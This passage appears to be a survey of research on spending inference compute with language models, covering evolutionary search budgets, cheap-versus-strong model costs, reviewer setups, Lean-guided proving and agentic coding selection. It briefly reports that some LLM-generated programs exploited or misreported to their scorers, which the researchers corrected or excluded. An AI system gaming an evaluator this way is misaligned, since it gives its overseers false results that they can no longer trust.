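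On Heilbronn triangles, the best adaptive plan raised the smallest model's score by 11 points, while switching to gpt-oss-20b raised it by 67 with a fifth of the attempts. On the autocorrelation problem, the model hardly mattered. The last two rows favor more evaluation, because gpt-oss-20b did slightly better than the larger gpt-oss-120b on all three problems with twice as many attempts. (The researchers didn't design the experiment to compare models, and an attempt by a gpt-oss model probably includes much more reasoning than one by a small Qwen model.)

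### Many short searches or a few long ones

A developer who settles on a search program still has to divide the budget between the number of searches and the number of steps in each. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolution or Illusion?* with OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule. They ran each program 40 times for 200 steps on each of five tasks, always with gpt-5-mini. From the logs, they could calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of searches or steps.

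The ranking of the three programs depended on how many times each one ran. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX was the worst of the three when each program ran once and the best when each ran 40 times.

When a developer keeps only the best run, a program with a lower average score can win if its scores vary more. Suppose program A scores 50 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and program B scores 47 with a standard deviation of 5. A is the better choice for a single run. But the best of 40 runs is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, which is about 54 for A and 58 for B.

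The Cloudcast reversal is doubtful, however. In a companion paper, the same team found that one of EvoX's best programs there had misreported its costs. After they corrected this, EvoX and AdaEvolve scored about the same at the budgets the team compared. The Heilbronn triangle problem is a safer example because its scorer checks each solution properly. The reversal there is real but small. AdaEvolve led by 0.0304 to 0.0296 after one search, and EvoX led by 0.0352 to 0.0350 after 40.

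Oved and colleagues also report that the best split differs between programs. On PRISM, a scheduling task for servers that run language models, the best split of a tenth of the full budget was four searches of 196 steps for EvoX and 36 searches of 22 steps for OpenEvolve. There was little to gain from the right split, though, because both programs scored about 26.25 in full-length runs, whether they ran once or 40 times.

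In Lin and colleagues' study of equation discovery, width instead means the number of candidates the model writes in each round before it sees any new scores. They tried total budgets from 1 to 128 candidates on 49 tasks in biology and materials science. The best width was usually between one candidate per round and all of them at once, and it tended to grow with the budget.

Wider rounds also save time because the candidates can run in parallel. On the biology tasks, increasing the candidates per round from one to 32 cut the running time from 7,622 to 1,586 seconds and raised accuracy from 96.5% to 98.4%. The method for choosing which candidates to build on mattered less, since building only on the current best and drawing from the whole history usually gave results within two points of each other. The accuracy gain from width in the biology example is also under two points, so the time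 saved is the clearer benefit. The accuracy figures also come from the same data that guided the search.

For a system like SimpleTES, these studies suggest trying a few values for the number of trajectories and the number of candidates per step before adding a more complicated selection rule.

### Evaluations, tokens or dollars

Guided search may use many more tokens than independent sampling to test the same number of candidates, because it puts earlier programs into each prompt. Suppose guided search reaches some target after 100 candidates that take 30,000 tokens each, and independent sampling reaches it after 400 candidates that take 5,000 each. Guided search then needs a quarter as many evaluations but uses 3 million tokens, compared with 2 million for independent sampling.

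Which method is cheaper depends on the price of a test. If a million tokens cost $1, guided search costs $3 plus 100 tests, and sampling costs $2 plus 400 tests. Sampling is cheaper only if a test costs less than a third of a cent. If each test is a laboratory experiment that costs $100, the cost of tokens is negligible.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the companion paper by Oved's team, measured token use in the same 600 runs. A candidate took an average of 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve and 34,000 with AdaEvolve, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Counting model calls instead of candidates has the same problem, because a call in an evolutionary search also uses several times as many tokens.

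When both methods used the same number of tokens and programs that exploited a scorer were excluded, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on Heilbronn triangles, it won by 23% to 28%. The team says this is because a good program for that problem can be improved repeatedly, while on the other tasks a new attempt is almost as good as an edit.

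Changing the unit had a smaller effect than the paper's title suggests. It reduced evolutionary search's average advantage from 9% to 7% and reversed only one of the 15 comparisons, where the difference was within the margin of error. Sampling had already nearly stopped improving, so its extra attempts added little. Evolutionary search was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget would probably have favored it.

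The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of budget unit. On Cloudcast, evolutionary search was roughly level with sampling when both used gpt-5-mini, but beat it by 53% to 59% when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini, its average lead over sampling on the three systems tasks was 30% with equal tokens. So a developer can't use a test on one model to predict how much a search program will help another.

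With a fixed token budget, the longer a model thinks about each candidate, the fewer candidates it can try. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) cites an experiment with a system called Vesper, in which more reasoning on fewer candidates beat a larger number of candidates. This is evidence against simply maximizing the number of evaluations, but it comes from a single task, circle packing.

Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, argue for measuring search budgets in evaluations, because they expect AI systems to move into fields where each test is a costly experiment. They also want to reward searches that make progress early. They ran four types of search for 500 evaluations on 12 programming tasks with one model. Beam search, which develops a fixed number of the best candidates in parallel, repeatedly improved fastest early on, but tree search and evolutionary search often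 caught up with or overtook it. So even when budgets are counted in evaluations, the best method can depend on how many are allowed.

### Fixed rules with one shared model

In the experiments so far, a program decides what the model sees and the model writes the next candidate. AI research agents do more themselves, including planning experiments, but most still follow a search rule their designers chose.

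*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six such agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, such as making a classifier more robust or protecting the privacy of training data. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each could test its ideas 100 times per run. Each agent ran three times on each task, for a total of 324 runs. The score is the improvement over a baseline as a share of the metric's range.

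With the model and the number of tests fixed, the search method made a considerable difference, but more complex methods did not reliably score higher. The AI Scientist v2, which has a four-stage tree search, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the result, averaged 0.192. The two weakest agents averaged 0.132, and one of them used the most theoretically principled form of tree search. Agents that used more tokens didn't do better either.

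Zou and colleagues think the simple rule works when many small changes help and gets stuck when few do. They built an agent that starts with the simple rule and explores several branches once progress stops, and it averaged 0.208. This supports their explanation, but they developed the idea from results on the same 18 tasks, so it needs a test on new ones.

### Agents that direct their own search

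*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the agent choose the search strategy. A coding agent looks up earlier attempts in a database, decides which to build on, writes its own tools, and runs experiments before it submits a candidate. A separate server scores the candidate and reports the result. When the agent gets stuck or rereading its history takes a lot of compute, it records what it learned and stops. A new agent then starts with the same database but without the previous agent's reasoning.

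The fairest comparison uses a task Anthropic once gave to job applicants, who had to make a program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor. Every system used Claude Opus 5 and had the same budget for it. CORAL is an earlier system whose agents also direct their own search. The table shows the number of cycles each system had reached at each level of spending (lower is better).

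| System | After $25 | After $50 | After $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of the others did with $100. On 11 other tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 100 submitted candidates, it had the best result on seven and tied for best on the other four. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the table.

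Letting the agent direct the search isn't enough to explain the gain either, because CORAL also does that and was no better than EvoX. Farahbakhsh and colleagues credit the database and the restarts. They found that a restart made an improvement more likely after more than five candidates without progress.

*AgentGA* (2026) gives some evidence that passing on earlier work helps. It runs autonomous agents inside a fixed genetic algorithm, so that new agents can start with the files of earlier ones. When every agent started from nothing, the results were better than those of one long-running agent but worse than those of the full system. Making more separate attempts therefore seems to have helped, and inheriting files seems to have helped further.

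### Better search or a better model?

AgentDiscover's lead over the other programs in the table is evidence for better search, since they all used the same model. But the agent also tests ideas privately before submitting them, and those tests aren't counted as evaluations. *CORAL* (2026) reports that attempts in which its agents ran such tests led to improvements more often than average. Some of the benefit of a self-directed agent may therefore come from these uncounted evaluations, although their cost is included when the systems have the same budget.

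The comparison with TTT-Discover is harder to interpret because the model changes as well. TTT-Discover spent about $500 per problem on training and sampling from the older gpt-oss-120b. AgentDiscover spent $10 with GPT-6 Sol or $100 with Claude Opus 5, and beat TTT-Discover on all eight tasks where their results could be compared. The newer models alone don't explain these wins, because CORAL used the same models and budgets and lost to TTT-Discover on seven of the eight tasks. On those seven, the much stronger models beat the weaker model's training and large evaluation budget only when they had a better search program.

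Results on the Erdős problem from several papers show the same thing. Lower bounds are better.

| Search program | Model | Candidates | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Claude Opus 4.6 | up to 100 | 0.38188 |
| Beck and colleagues | Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 35,840 | 0.38090 |
| CORAL | Claude Opus 4.6 | up to 100 | 0.38089 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b, with training | 25,600 | 0.38088 |
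| AgentDiscover | Claude Opus 4.6 | up to 100 submitted | 0.38077 |

Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that many evaluations of a small model's work beat a frontier model. Someone who saw only the second and last rows would conclude the opposite. The frontier model is the same in both cases. (The rows don't have equal costs, and AgentDiscover's private tests are missing from its count.)

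These results don't show that AgentDiscover can make up for a weak model. The model plans the search, so a weaker one would probably search worse as well as write worse candidates. Farahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they never tried different models on the same task. In one experiment, they used the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to search, with and without advice from Claude Opus 4.6, which had read the records of earlier sessions. With the advice, the next agent beat the previous best within two candidates in 73% of cases, compared with 33% without it. But the advice came from a much stronger model, so here too the effect of better search can't be separated from the effect of a better model.

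*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) directly compares models inside one agent-based search system, EvoTrias, but on only one task, a signal-processing problem. EvoTrias scored 0.733 with GLM-5.2 and 0.831 with Claude Opus 5. The five search programs that Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran on signal processing with Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.729 and 0.795. If the two papers scored the problem in the same way, changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the search program. The scoring may have differed, because Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to correct a scorer that programs could exploit.

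## Can a cheaper model replace a stronger one once every call is paid for?

A cheaper model saves money only if its attempts and the calls that choose among them together cost less than an equally good answer from a stronger model. A low price per token doesn't guarantee this. In the measurements by Yang and colleagues in the first section, one answer from GLM-5 cost more than one from Claude Opus 5.5. Those figures come from SELF-POT, a benchmark that compares cheap models with a stronger one and counts the cost of every call a method makes, including calls that only select or criticize answers.

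### How SELF-POT works

SELF-POT has 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems from AtCoder contests, 160 workflows in which an agent operates simulated apps, and 30 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. The team fixed this set before running any model on it. The five cheap models are DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ("Flash" below), Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2.5, all of which reason before answering. Opus 5.5, the stronger model, gets one attempt at each task.

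The cheap models also answer once, and then try up to three ways of using more computation on the mathematics and programming problems:

- **Two candidates and a rule.** In programming, the system submits the program that passes more of the public examples in the problem statement. In mathematics it takes a majority vote, but two answers that disagree produce a tie, and the first one wins. So this method costs twice as much as a single answer in mathematics and scores almost the same.
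- **Three candidates and a judge.** The same model reads all three and picks one.
- **Revision.** The model criticizes its answer and rewrites it if it finds a fault. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next could hold enough text for this.

In workflows and terminal tasks, an agent's actions change its surroundings, so the system can't discard a bad attempt and start again. The model instead drafts two or four plans and carries out only the one it picks. In the revision method, it reviews its progress after every two turns.

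The table shows how many tasks each model solved and the average cost per task. Flash had the best result of the cheap models in every domain.

| Domain | Opus, one attempt | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 57, $0.103 | 46, $0.051 | 52, $0.176 |
| Programming (100) | 93, $0.028 | 99, $0.013 | 99, $0.027 |
| App workflows (160) | 148, $0.097 | 78, $0.020 | 82, $0.020 |
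| Terminal tasks (30) | 13, $1.93 | 3, $0.307 | 3, $0.363 |

### Paying for extra correct answers in mathematics

Flash's price per output token is a seventeenth of Opus's, but a single mathematics answer from Flash cost half as much as one from Opus, so Flash must have written roughly eight times as many tokens. Only two Flash answers could therefore fit within the cost of one Opus answer. Three Flash candidates and a judge solved 52 problems for 17.6 cents each, while Opus solved 57 for 10.3 cents each. Revision, the best Flash method that cost no more than Opus, solved 48.

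A better judge would not have closed the gap, because Flash's three candidates included a correct answer on only 54 problems. The break-even formula would have wrongly predicted that slightly more than two attempts were enough to match Opus, because it assumes all problems are equally hard.

The judge itself was poor value. A majority vote among the same three answers got 50 problems right, two fewer than the judge, and cost 3.2 cents less per problem, so each additional correct answer from the judge cost 96 cents. Across all five models, judging produced 186 correct answers from 292 sets of candidates and voting produced 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

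These conclusions depend on the time of day, because DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours. Most of the experiment ran off-peak, but Yang and colleagues used the peak price in their main results. At half price, Flash with a judge costs 8.8 cents per problem and the vote costs 7.2 cents, both less than Opus. A buyer who can accept a few more wrong answers might then choose either one.

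But a simple mixture of models would probably do better even at the lower price. Suppose the buyer sends four-fifths of the problems, chosen at random, to Opus and the rest to Flash for one answer each. That also costs about 8.8 cents per problem, and at the accuracies above it would get about 55 of the 60 right, compared with 52 for Flash with a judge. The buyer doesn't need to know which problems are hard. (All these scores come from one run per method, and Flash's rise from 46 to 52 is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.)

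### Lost programs and a missing library

In programming, the five models together submitted 376 correct programs out of 500 with three candidates and a judge, down from 419 with a single attempt. These totals alone don't establish that more candidates make programming worse, or that the models judge code badly.

The main cause was that the system often submitted nothing, even when it already had finished programs, because the judging call failed to return a usable choice. Sometimes this happened because the model ran out of tokens. Yang and colleagues later applied other selection rules to the saved candidates.

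| How the system chose among the same candidates | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no submission if judging fails | 376 |
| Judge, with the first non-empty program if judging fails | 437 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 |
| Perfect choice | 457 |

The second rule recovers 61 correct submissions at no extra cost and turns the loss into a gain of 3.6 points over single attempts. Selecting with the public examples does better still, yielding a correct submission on 99% of the problems that at least one candidate solves. It also lowers the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model, because the system no longer needs the judge. Nearly 4,000 test runs took only 14 minutes on four parallel processes.

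Some of this gain comes from better choices, not only from always submitting something. In 98 sets that contained both correct and incorrect programs, selecting programs by the public examples yielded a correct one 94 times, compared with 78 times for the judge with the fallback.

SELF-POT's best evidence for spending on evaluation is that using the public examples to choose among three candidates raised GLM-5 from 66 correct programs to 87, at a cost of 31 cents per problem. Flash solved 99 with one attempt per problem, for 1.3 cents each. The improvement is useful to anyone who has to use GLM-5, but Flash is the better choice for everyone else.

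"One attempt" also includes some evaluation here, because every model could run its program on the public examples before submitting it. Flash's score therefore shows only that the model didn't need a second candidate on these problems, not that testing is unnecessary.

Opus's score of 93 has an odd explanation. Six of its seven failures were programs that used numpy, a common Python library for numerical work, which the grading system didn't have. With numpy installed, all six passed and Opus scored 99. Before this correction, gpt-oss-120b seemed to beat Opus by 97 to 93 with two candidates and the public examples, though at nearly twice the cost. (Opus was partly at fault, since it could have run those programs before submitting them and would have seen the error.)

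### When the model can't start over

On app workflows, Opus completed 148 tasks and the best cheap method completed 82, but Opus cost about five times as much per task. Flash was cheaper per completed workflow, at 4 cents compared with 10 for Opus. However, about half of Flash's attempts failed, and a failed attempt may leave behind changes that someone has to find and undo. The benchmark's costs don't include that cleanup.

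Extra computation helped little or did harm. Having Flash choose between two plans raised its total from 78 to 82, while having it review its own progress lowered the total to 55. The experiment didn't really test planning for two other models. With two plans, MiniMax failed on 159 of the 160 tasks and gpt-oss-120b on 117 because they didn't return a plan or a choice in the required form. Those runs cost a fraction of a cent each, so they would look misleadingly economical on a chart of costs.

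Terminal tasks were much more expensive. Opus solved 13 of 30 at $1.93 per task. Flash solved three at $0.31 per task, and no method improved Flash's result. At Opus's price, Flash could have made six complete attempts at each task. SELF-POT doesn't allow this, because repeated attempts would require a fresh copy of the environment for each one and a way to choose the best result.

### Hiring the stronger model as a reviewer

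A cheap model that can't replace a stronger one might still do most of the writing while the stronger model corrects its mistakes. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested this with 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. In each of 48 pairs, one model answered a question, and the other read the full answer and either kept or corrected it. The models then swapped roles, giving 96 combinations.

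Review beat the stronger model working alone in only nine of 96 combinations. Its gains look large when compared only with the model that wrote the first answer. When Qwen3-8B reviewed mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B scored 6.4 points higher solving the problems itself than it did as a reviewer.

The next table gives averages over the 48 pairs. Zhang and Shrestha measured the compute used by a call as the model's number of parameters times the total number of input and output tokens. In the last row, both models answer independently and a small statistical program picks one of the two answers.

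| Method | Cost, relative to the stronger model alone | Accuracy, relative to the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model writes, stronger reviews | 2.8 times | −3.0 points |
| Stronger model writes, weaker reviews | 2.6 times | −1.6 points |
| Both write, a program picks | 1.9 times | +1.2 points |

Review is expensive because the reviewer has to read a whole solution and then write nearly as much as it would to solve the question alone. It is also less accurate because the reviewer tends to follow the answer it is shown. On questions that only the stronger model had solved alone, it gave the right answer just 40% of the time after reading the weaker model's solution. The weaker model did so just 17% of the time when it reviewed the stronger model's solutions to questions that only the weaker model had solved alone.

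The reviewer abandons correct answers because it sees the other model's wrong solution, not because it takes a second look. Zhang and Shrestha tested this with a control in which the reviewer saw its own earlier solution instead. Of 468 correct mathematics answers that the other model had missed, the reviewer kept 467 in the control but only 306 when it saw the other model's solution.

Choosing between independent answers avoids this problem, but the gain is small. Choosing perfectly would have added 7.6 points to the stronger model's accuracy, and the selection program achieved about 15% of that. The program learns from questions with known answers, using features such as answer length and the probabilities the models gave their own tokens. A simpler rule, which takes the answer whose tokens had the higher average probability, needs no such questions but scored 3.7 points below the stronger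 model. A commercial judging model did much better than either, adding 4.1 points for at most 21 cents per 1,000 questions.

These results cover fairly small models, which mostly answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B still scored about 3 points lower as a reviewer than it did alone in the two mathematics combinations the researchers tried. The reviewers also had no tests to run, even on programming tasks, so the only check on an answer was another model's opinion.

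### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker supplies that missing information. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs, to guide two inexpensive models as they tried to prove 244 competition theorems. The model first writes five complete proofs of each theorem. If Lean rejects all five, the system uses its error reports, which give the line where each proof failed, why it failed, and what remained to be proved. The system keeps the steps before the failing line and prompts the model to continue from there. It also tries to replace the broken step using standard automatic proof methods, which needs no model call.

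| Method | Claude Haiku 5.5, theorems proved | Claude Haiku 5.5, total cost | GPT-6 Luna, theorems proved | GPT-6 Luna, total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent proofs | 175 | $0.67 | 149 | $0.89 |
| Five proofs, then one round of search | 204 | $0.91 | 189 | $1.31 |
| Five proofs, then the full search | 212 | $1.44 | 202 | $2.25 |

The costs cover all 244 theorems but not the computer that runs Lean. With the full search, Luna proved 27 more theorems than Haiku did with five independent attempts. A weaker model with more evaluation therefore beat a stronger one with less, at 3.4 times the cost.

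The table also shows that Haiku needed only one round of search to prove 204 theorems, two more than Luna proved with its full search, at 40% of the cost. Both models have the same price per token, and Luna used more tokens, so the better model was also cheaper to run. VERITAS is good evidence that checking proofs and using the error reports helps, but it doesn't test whether a cheap model can replace an expensive one.

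Search narrowed the gap between Haiku and the weaker model, Luna, from 10.6 percentage points to 4.1, mainly because Luna had more theorems left to prove. It proved similar shares of the theorems that each model's first five attempts had missed, 54% for Haiku and 56% for Luna. Acharya and colleagues conclude that search helps the weaker model more, which is true in absolute terms.

How a system uses the feedback also affects its cost. Acharya and colleagues built versions of three earlier methods and ran them with the same models and the same first five proofs. Their searches proved fewer theorems than VERITAS and cost more, at $1.87 to $3.47 compared with $0.77 and $1.36. One of the earlier methods calls the model separately for each proof step, which takes thousands of calls. Some of VERITAS's savings come from using automatic methods to complete nearly correct proofs that Lean had rejected.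 Ten of Haiku's 37 additional proofs and 17 of Luna's 53 were completed this way, without another model call.

### Eight attempts on your own hardware

In all the comparisons so far, every attempt adds its full cost, but this isn't so when one person runs a model on a machine that would otherwise be mostly idle. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) studied this case with Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models from 2024. The 7-billion-parameter version got eight attempts at each task, and the 32-billion-parameter version got one. For the smaller model, the system picked a program that passed the visible tests, and separate hidden tests determined whether it was correct.

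| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt | Speed of the 7B model, relative to the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times |

The smaller model matched the larger one on two benchmarks and outperformed it on the other two. It finished all eight attempts before the larger model finished one, and it used less electricity on every benchmark.

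Eight attempts can be this fast because of how chips run language models. To write each token, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. With a single text to write, the processors spend most of their time waiting for the weights to arrive. If the chip writes eight texts side by side, it can read the weights once and use them for all eight. In a simplified model,

time per token = (time to read the weights) × max(1, B / B*)

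where B is the number of texts the chip is writing at once, and B* is the number at which the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. For the Nvidia B200 chip in this experiment, B* is about 290. Real attempts aren't quite free even below that limit. On MBPP+, eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one.

On a busy server, other people's requests already fill this spare capacity. If the chip is writing 290 texts for 290 users, every extra attempt takes extra time. The 7-billion-parameter model is then faster only in proportion to how much smaller it is, so it can make about four attempts in the time the larger model needs for one. Eight attempts would take nearly twice as long as the larger model's single attempt. Companies that sell access to models try to keep their chips busy, which is presumably why each attempt in SELF-POT cost the full price.

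The larger model had only one attempt in the table. With 50 attempts each, it was ahead on three of the four benchmarks, and its lead was largest on LiveCodeBench, at 38.3% to 33.7%. More attempts can't fully make up for the smaller model's size there, because in 50 attempts it produced a correct program for only 37.1% of the tasks, compared with 42.9% for the larger one. On the other three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts was nearly the same for every model size from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models were mostly just more likely to solve those tasks on the first attempt.

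The advantage also depends on good tests. When a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model had to write its own tests, it scored between 1.1 and 3.9 points below the larger model's single answer on the four benchmarks, even with eight attempts. More attempts didn't solve the problem on BigCodeBench, where it scored 53.5% after 50 attempts with its own tests and 67.9% with the visible tests. Many of the tests it wrote gave the same results for correct and incorrect programs.

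A smaller experiment found a similar result for speed. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) gave the same 7-billion-parameter model as many attempts as it could make in the time the 32-billion-parameter model took for one. The smaller model did better on all ten groups of Python tasks. In C#, it was slightly ahead on six groups, level on two and behind on two. However, the score measured similarity to a reference program, so a high score doesn't mean the code worked.

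### Memory, time and money

How the same two models compare can depend on which resource the user is short of. Galanti and colleagues measured the values in the first three rows below for the comparison on the B200. The last row follows from the models' sizes, assuming all answers are equally long.

| Resource | Eight attempts by the 7B model, relative to one by the 32B model |
|---|---|
| Memory | 0.23 times |
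| Waiting time, with one user | 0.17 to 0.77 times |
| Electricity, with one user | 0.15 to 0.77 times |
| Arithmetic | 1.9 times |

Someone with a laptop cares most about the first two rows. The larger model's weights take up 66 gigabytes, too much for most personal computers, while the smaller model's take up 15. If the larger model doesn't fit, its price and speed are irrelevant, and the user is choosing whether to run the smaller model once or several times.

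However, the larger model can also be compressed. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces it to 19 gigabytes, and changed its single-attempt accuracy by less than one point on each of the four benchmarks. A user with 24 gigabytes of free memory could therefore run the larger model and let it make several attempts too. The case for the small model is strongest on machines with less memory, because its 4-bit version needs only about 6 gigabytes.

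Saving memory can also increase running time. Galanti and colleagues compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to about one bit per weight, which reduced the memory its weights need from 55 gigabytes to 4. The compressed version matched the original's single-attempt accuracy with two to four attempts. But on the B200, those attempts took longer than the original's single attempt on three of the four benchmarks, and more than twice as long on MBPP+. On Apple computers, four attempts with the compressed version were slower than one with the original on an M3 Max chip, but about 1.6 times as fast on the newer M5 Pro. The number of attempts at which a small model stops being worthwhile can differ even between two chips from the same company, so no single number applies in general.

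Long reasoning would probably reduce the small model's advantage. The Qwen2.5-Coder models write short programs with little reasoning first, while a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens per attempt. Parallel attempts can share the weights, but each needs its own stored data about earlier tokens, and Sadhukhan and colleagues measured the memory this takes.

These savings matter to someone who buys answers through an API only if the provider passes them on. Which method is cheaper can also depend on the formula used to estimate price. Zhang and Shrestha first counted tokens read and tokens written equally, and in all 48 pairs, choosing between two independent answers was cheaper than having the weaker model review the stronger one's answer. Providers usually charge more for written tokens, and when the researchers counted each of those four times, choosing was cheaper in only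 28 pairs, because review involves so much reading.

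## What changes when each candidate is a whole agent run?

A candidate sorting routine is a page of code that a test program can run in seconds. An agent repairing a software project produces each candidate through a long session of reading files, running commands, editing code and reacting to errors. Repeated sampling can still work, but each extra candidate takes more compute and time. The agent may also make changes that can't be undone, and the record of its session may be too long for a judge to read in full.

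### Tasks that can start over

Repeated sampling depends on failed attempts having no lasting effects. For work on a code repository, a developer can ensure this by giving each run its own copy in a separate container (an isolated software environment) and keeping only the best repair. Web research mostly meets this condition too, since reading a page doesn't change it.

Picking the best of eight agent runs doesn't help if each run has already emailed the customer. The system can instead write eight drafts and send one, but then the evaluator has to choose without seeing the customer's reaction. SELF-POT's app workflows had a similar limitation, and choosing between two plans helped very little. A simulated copy of the environment would allow complete attempts, but someone has to build it, and it may not behave like the real one.

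### Choosing among software repairs

Software repair is the best-studied case in which runs can start over. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, argue that the main obstacle there is the form in which a system stores its earlier attempts. A run's record contains useful findings, but also pages of terminal output and dead ends. Their system therefore works with summaries:

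1. The model makes 16 independent runs, each in its own container, and summarizes each one: its main hypotheses, its progress and what went wrong.
2. The model compares the summaries two at a time in a knockout tournament, with eight votes per match, until four remain.
3. It makes 16 new runs in fresh containers, with the four summaries in the prompt.
4. A second tournament picks one of the new runs, and the system submits its result.

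The tournaments never use the benchmark's hidden tests, so the scores measure accuracy and not just coverage.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one run | SWE-bench Verified, full method | Terminal-Bench 2.0, one run | Terminal-Bench 2.0, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.6% | 47.0% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.6% | 52.5% | 64.8% |

These are large gains for models that were already strong, but they take 32 runs, 32 summaries and 216 votes per task. On Terminal-Bench, Opus with the full method beat a single run by Gemini, the better model there. When both models used the method, Gemini led by 5.7 points, close to its 5.5-point lead with one run each. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus went from behind Gemini to ahead of it, but by only five tasks out of 500.

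A tournament can only select a correct repair that is already among the candidates, but a second-round run can combine partial findings from several failed runs. Opus solved one Terminal-Bench task in the second round that all 16 of its first runs had failed. The second-round runs also did better when the summaries came from better runs, so the first tournament helps even though the system submits none of its winners.

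Kim and colleagues found that judges chose better from summaries than from full records, with both models and on both benchmarks tested. Comparing two summaries at a time also worked better than comparing up to 16 together. But *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), an earlier study by the OPPO AI Agent Team, found that judging all the candidates as a list worked best. The right group size may therefore depend on the task and on what the judge reads.

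Selection can also help very little. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters and a separate model trained to rank its repairs. With three runs per task on SWE-bench Verified, choosing a repair through a tournament that compared every pair solved 62.8% of the tasks, compared with 61.5% for choosing at random.

Another way to save tokens is to judge runs before they finish. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tests a judge that predicts from the early part of a coding run whether it will succeed. With eight runs to choose from, this raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 58.6% for a random choice to 65.2%. It used about twice as many tokens as a single run, because the system stopped most of the runs early. Another judge, which waited for all eight runs to finish, used about eight times as many tokens as a single run and reached only 61.6%. With a second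 model, early judging raised the score from 64.5% to 70.2% but used about six times the tokens of a single run, presumably because that model's runs were shorter and stopping them early saved less.

A system can avoid reading the records by running the code. In TEX, a framework from Salesforce, each agent writes both a repair and a test that reproduces the problem. The system runs every repair against the other agents' tests, and the agents use the results to improve their repairs in the next round. With eight agents, each round takes 56 test runs, which may use far less compute than having a model read eight sessions. But the tests depend on the agents' understanding of the problem, and agents built on the same model may all misunderstand it in the same way.

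The idea that such methods can replace a larger model is older than these systems. *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model solved 46% of SWE-bench Verified, more than some larger models, by searching at the important decisions in a repair and dropping unpromising directions. But the researchers had also trained the model on examples of software development, so search explains only part of the result.

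### Many single calls or one agent

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared three methods on 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces, with a budget of at most $2 per problem. The first repeatedly asked the model for a complete program, with no tools and no memory of earlier attempts. The second gave the whole budget to a single run of SWE-agent, a standard coding agent that can use a terminal to run its program and fix the errors. The third split the budget among three separate SWE-agent runs.

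Repeated single calls solved the most problems at any given cost across models and all three contest divisions, and they still did when Dong and Shigida counted model calls instead of dollars. The agents most often failed because their algorithms were too slow for the time limit. Some kept adjusting a wrong approach when they needed a different one, which a fresh call is a cheap way to get.

The comparison favors single calls in one respect. Single calls produced many programs per problem, while each agent run produced one solution, and a problem counted as solved if the official Codeforces judge accepted any of the programs. The figures for single calls therefore measure coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct program. A programmer without such a judge would solve fewer problems, because they could not always tell which program was correct.

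Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for choosing between methods. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose a single call costs 5 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent run costs 50 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. The call scores 7.1 and the run scores 3.2. The programmer can make ten calls for the price of one agent run, with a 97% chance that at least one succeeds.

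The rule depends on the value of p for each problem. If a single call has no chance of success, the agent is the better choice however much it costs. Single calls often have no chance in software repair, because the model has to look through the project before it can know what to change. Dong and Shigida limit their conclusion to self-contained problems, and they tested only one agent framework.

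Several short agent runs may be a better use of money than one long run. On the most closely studied problem, the agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls, because each call had to include a longer history than the last.

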